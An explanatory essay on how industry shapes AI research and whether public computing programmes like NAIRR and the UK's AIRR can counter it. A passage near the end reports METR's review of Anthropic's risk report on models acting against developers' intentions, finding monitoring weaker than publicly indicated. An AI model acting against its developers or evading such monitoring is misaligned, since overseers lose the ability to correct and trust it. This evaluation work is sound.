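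It does not explain why universities publish so little on the same problems. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep the records of how people use their systems, and they propose giving researchers access. Missing data cannot be the whole reason, because academics can test a public chatbot's medical advice or persuasiveness without those records. They also blame a concern with catastrophic risks from future AI, which they say spread from company laboratories to universities and drew attention to the model itself instead of its everyday use, but they do not test this explanation. If universities had much more compute, some of them might do more of the research that companies already do.

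### Money as a second channel

Companies can also influence research by funding researchers they don't employ. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measures this funding using the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, since some authors forget to acknowledge funding. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all the papers.

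Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. These medians are a better guide than the study's percentages of highly cited papers, which are based on the h5-index. This index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers from the past five years have at least $h$ citations each. The researchers divided each group's index by its number of papers, which gives $570/4801 \approx 12\%$ for company-funded papers and $893/25190 \approx 4\%$ for papers with other funding. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The method favours the smaller group because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers.

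The paper also claims "greater insularity" in its title, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was only 2 percentage points above the average across all three groups. The other two groups favoured their own kind more strongly. Company-funded papers also cited work that was about three months newer on average. The study shows that company money goes to widely read papers, but it offers little evidence that the money changed their content.

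Company ties may matter most when governments use research to decide whether to regulate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators who wait for strong evidence are relying on the companies they regulate to help produce it. They compare this to the tobacco industry, which promoted doubt to delay action. They also note that a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had for-profit company ties that the article did not list. They propose starting with rules that produce information, such as a duty to register large models and report incidents.

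*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which deals mostly with social media, describes how such bias can arise without fraud. In its example, Meta's researchers used a lenient significance threshold ($p < 0.1$) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, but a stricter one was used in joint studies with academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election. In one of the election studies, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The raw $p$-value was 0.015, but correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, so the example does not prove bad faith, but a reader who compares the two studies would get too favourable a picture of the platform.

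One reply is that a conflict of interest justifies checking evidence but not regulating without it. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who call for evidence-based policy, ask for a high standard of proof only before "highly committal" policies, because a costly rule aimed at the wrong risk can also do harm. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Tobacco companies hid the dangers of their product, while AI companies publish a good deal about the dangers of theirs, though much less about some everyday harms. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying restrictions on what developers may do, but not rules on reporting.

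### Selection or influence

None of this research shows that companies caused the difference in topics. Researchers who like large-scale deep learning have a reason to join companies, which have the compute. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 60 of whom work on deep learning and 40 on other methods, and companies hire 30 of the 60. Deep learning then makes up all company research and 43% of university research. A study of diversity would find companies much narrower, even though nobody has changed topic and the field is still split 60 to 40.

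The evidence on elite universities has the same problem. Their narrow research could result from working with companies. But AlexNet came from a university, and elite universities may have taken up deep learning because it worked, just as companies did.

Selection can still change a field over time. If companies offer the best salaries and the most compute to people who know deep learning, students may choose it with those jobs in mind. Funding can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists who already hold views that suit it and does not interfere with their work. The scientists do not change their minds, but they publish more, win promotion and train more students than their colleagues. In such cases companies influence what gets studied, even though a researcher who took their money could truthfully say it made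 no difference to their work.

Following individual researchers would help to separate these possibilities. If people turn to deep learning only after joining a company, the employer probably had some effect. If they do so some years earlier, that would suggest that companies hire people already working on it or that researchers are preparing for the job. Klinger and colleagues proposed studying researchers who move to companies, and whether organisations that work with companies or cite them narrow their research. Liang and colleagues did not account for such moves either, though they noted that most company researchers had trained in universities.

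## Whether public computing is the right remedy

The idea of giving AI researchers public computing power predates the *Science* article. In 2020, the United States began planning the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme for sharing computing power, data and models with researchers. In January 2023, just over five weeks before Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published their article, a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

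In a later essay for Brookings, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson welcomed NAIRR but considered its $2.6 billion modest compared with industry spending. They wanted governments to provide cloud computing for start-ups as well as academics. They also made several proposals unrelated to computing. The United States could pay top researchers to stay in universities, as the Canada Research Chairs programme does with extra money for salaries and grants. It could also admit more immigrants with AI skills, which would give organisations that can't compete with large companies more people to hire. A more diverse workforce might take up neglected subjects, and they cited a finding that women scientists produced more biomedical patents focused on women's health. They also wanted academics and other independent experts to have the access and resources to audit the most important commercial systems.

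The proposals about people matter because new PhDs were already moving into companies before deep learning made computing expensive, so more chips alone are unlikely to bring them back. Research chairs alone are not enough either. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite Canada as a model for such chairs, but also as an example of an academic chip shortage.

### What governments have built

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, leads NAIRR and launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. The counts of teams and projects cover only successful applicants, so, unlike the Canadian figures, they do not measure unmet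 demand.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple application process. Researchers submit a proposal of less than three pages, and at least two reviewers judge whether the work is feasible, needs the resources and fits the programme's aims, which include making AI easier to interpret and trust. A committee then matches the chosen projects to machines or services and may change how much each receives. Researchers must work in the United States, use the resources within 12 months and make their results openly available.

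The government-funded machines available in January 2026 had 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 chips or close relatives, and a larger number of older, slower chips. About 900 teams in two and a half years is 360 a year, so if each team used its share for a full year, an equal split would give it $1360/360 \approx 3.8$ of the newer chips. Actual shares vary widely because some teams use older chips or company clouds, some need chips only for a course, and other research programmes share some of the machines. Four chips are enough to test or adapt many existing models but far too few to train a leading one.

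In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a long-term service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, help users and coordinate the owners of the machines. The award does not pay for new supercomputers.

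NSF had announced a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs a month earlier. It will initially fund up to ten hubs, with $4 million to $12 million each over five years, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. Here too NSF will pay for coordination, specialist staff and training, while universities, states, companies and philanthropists supply the computers. In October 2026, more than 14 universities in ten states formed a consortium in the Southeast to pool their computing resources. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026) reports that the founding members had already invested about $1 billion between them.

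Together, the operations centre and the hubs will cost NSF about $27 million a year, a sixteenth of what the task force proposed for NAIRR. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out what NSF and other agencies spend on the supercomputers themselves. The awards also run out after five years. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to establish NAIRR in law. That would protect it better than temporary awards, although Congress would still have to approve the funding.

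The United Kingdom has concentrated more on building machines. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers, began with a £250 million investment focused on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. AIRR serves small and medium-sized companies as well as academics and public researchers, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

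In November 2026 the UK government published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage that it had commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. The consultants called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. They counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the study period, although demand from start-ups was beginning to strain it. About two-fifths of users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, but users who want the service to continue have a reason to praise it, and their answers cannot show what they would have achieved without it. The same problem affects a companion report, which estimates that public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1.

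The *Science* article said that Europe had no initiative comparable to NAIRR. That is no longer true of Britain, which now has AIRR. In 2024 the European Union began choosing sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers.

### Whether public computing can keep pace

Sceptics doubt that public programmes can ever be large enough. The task force's $2.6 billion over six years is about $433 million a year. The 2023 article's figure of $340 billion for industry is about 785 times that, but it is probably mostly sales. The $29 billion that companies spent on AI research and development in the United States in 2021 is 67 times the task force's annual figure.

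The gap in chips is wider. The *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The machines on NAIRR's list have 1,360 H100-class chips in total, about one for every 12,600 H100 equivalents worldwide. Vista, which has the most, has 608, or about one for every 28,000.

Public machines also fall behind quickly. Isambard-AI was the world's 11th most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and Dawn was 92nd, but a year later they were 15th and 117th, according to Salmon. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) warns that hardware costs and the number of US researchers who rely on such systems are both rising faster than public investment.

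A British forecast supports the same conclusion. The consultancy Technopolis expects annual demand for AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from between 33 and 40 billion H100-hours to 1.1 trillion. If the forecast covers only the United Kingdom, the starting figure is hard to believe, because 33 billion hours would require 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than a fifth of world capacity. But if the growth rate is roughly right, even a twentyfold expansion of AIRR would not keep up with demand.

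Supporters of public computing reply that it does not have to keep up, because auditing a model takes far less compute than building one. For a standard language model with $N$ parameters, training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Running the finished model takes about $2N$ operations per token. An audit that uses $T$ tokens therefore needs this fraction of the compute used for training:

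$$\frac{2NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{3D}$$

Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and an auditor collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The audit generates a billion tokens and uses about 1/45,000 of the training compute. If the model has 32 billion parameters, a single H100 running at a fifth of its top speed could generate the answers in about four days.

The supporters are right about this kind of audit, but some research on harm needs much more computing. To find out which training data made a model biased, a researcher may have to retrain it several times on different data. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also wanted public alternatives to commercial models, and those require training too.

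### Dependence on cloud companies

Critics such as the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, argue that public programmes that buy computing from large cloud companies deepen dependence on them. The companies gain customers and still control the machines.

NAIRR's experience partly supports this objection. In December 2024, Bruch reported an NSF grant to help NAIRR teams use Nvidia's DGX Cloud. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed that service, along with Amazon's and Google's clouds, as "on pause" without giving a reason. Microsoft and IBM were still taking part. Researchers can do useful work on a company's cloud while it is available, but planning a long project around it is risky.

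Companies also take part in allocating resources. The committee that matches projects to machines and services includes a representative of every provider, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, which offer access to their models. A researcher who wants to use OpenAI's contribution to look for faults in its models may therefore have to reveal the plan to the company first. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from private partners, but only if they request only government-funded resources. Nothing here suggests that a company has blocked a critical project, though some researchers might avoid proposing one.

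Publicly funded supercomputers, like those in Britain, reduce cloud companies' control but not chipmakers'. Every H100-class chip on NAIRR's list comes from Nvidia, which also intends to support the regional hubs. Public machines can also stay in service for a long time. NAIRR still offers 472 of Nvidia's V100 chips, a model from 2017, whereas a cloud customer can move to newer chips as soon as the company installs them. Renting therefore suits short projects that need the latest hardware. The case for public machines is strongest for long projects and for research that a cloud company might dislike.

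### Access to what companies know

Other researchers would give priority to access to information that only the companies have, because some questions depend on it. Strauss and colleagues made this point about records of how people use AI systems, and it also applies to information about the companies' own safety measures.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested what outsiders can learn when a company gives them more access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low. But the internal version contained examples that were missing from the public one, and that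 they could not have obtained with more computing power. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR soon had much closer access, spending over eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and saw internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's August report had also covered the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's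 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment and used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. This kind of oversight needs skilled people and a company's cooperation much more than it needs a supercomputer.

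Cooperation also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which helps readers judge how far to trust them. A company can also refuse to let evaluators in, and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. A legal right of access would deal with refusals, but lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies and how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Access alone also would not help universities train students or build their own models.

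### Open models

Researchers can study an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without anyone's cooperation. They can examine its internal workings as well as its answers and keep using the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wrote in their Brookings essay that most open-source models were far behind in quality. That judgement is now dated, since the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 can match Grok 4 on several benchmarks. The model's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. The institute also publishes OLMo's training data and code. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data, which makes it much harder for outsiders to find out why a model behaves as it does.

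Open models cannot replace access to commercial ones. A study of OLMo is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT gives its users bad medical advice, because the two have different training and ChatGPT also has its own instructions, filters and search tools. Companies keep the records of what people ask their chatbots and what they do with the answers. Companies also make many of the strongest open-weight models, and can stop releasing new ones at any time.

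A non-profit like the Allen Institute does not depend on selling its models, and public machines are large enough to support work of this kind. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If each of Vista's 608 chips managed $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, the machine would finish in roughly 55 days. Experiments beforehand would add to that, and other users would lose the machine in the meantime. NAIRR has so far divided its resources among hundreds of teams, which gives many researchers a chance to take part but leaves few of them able to train a large model.
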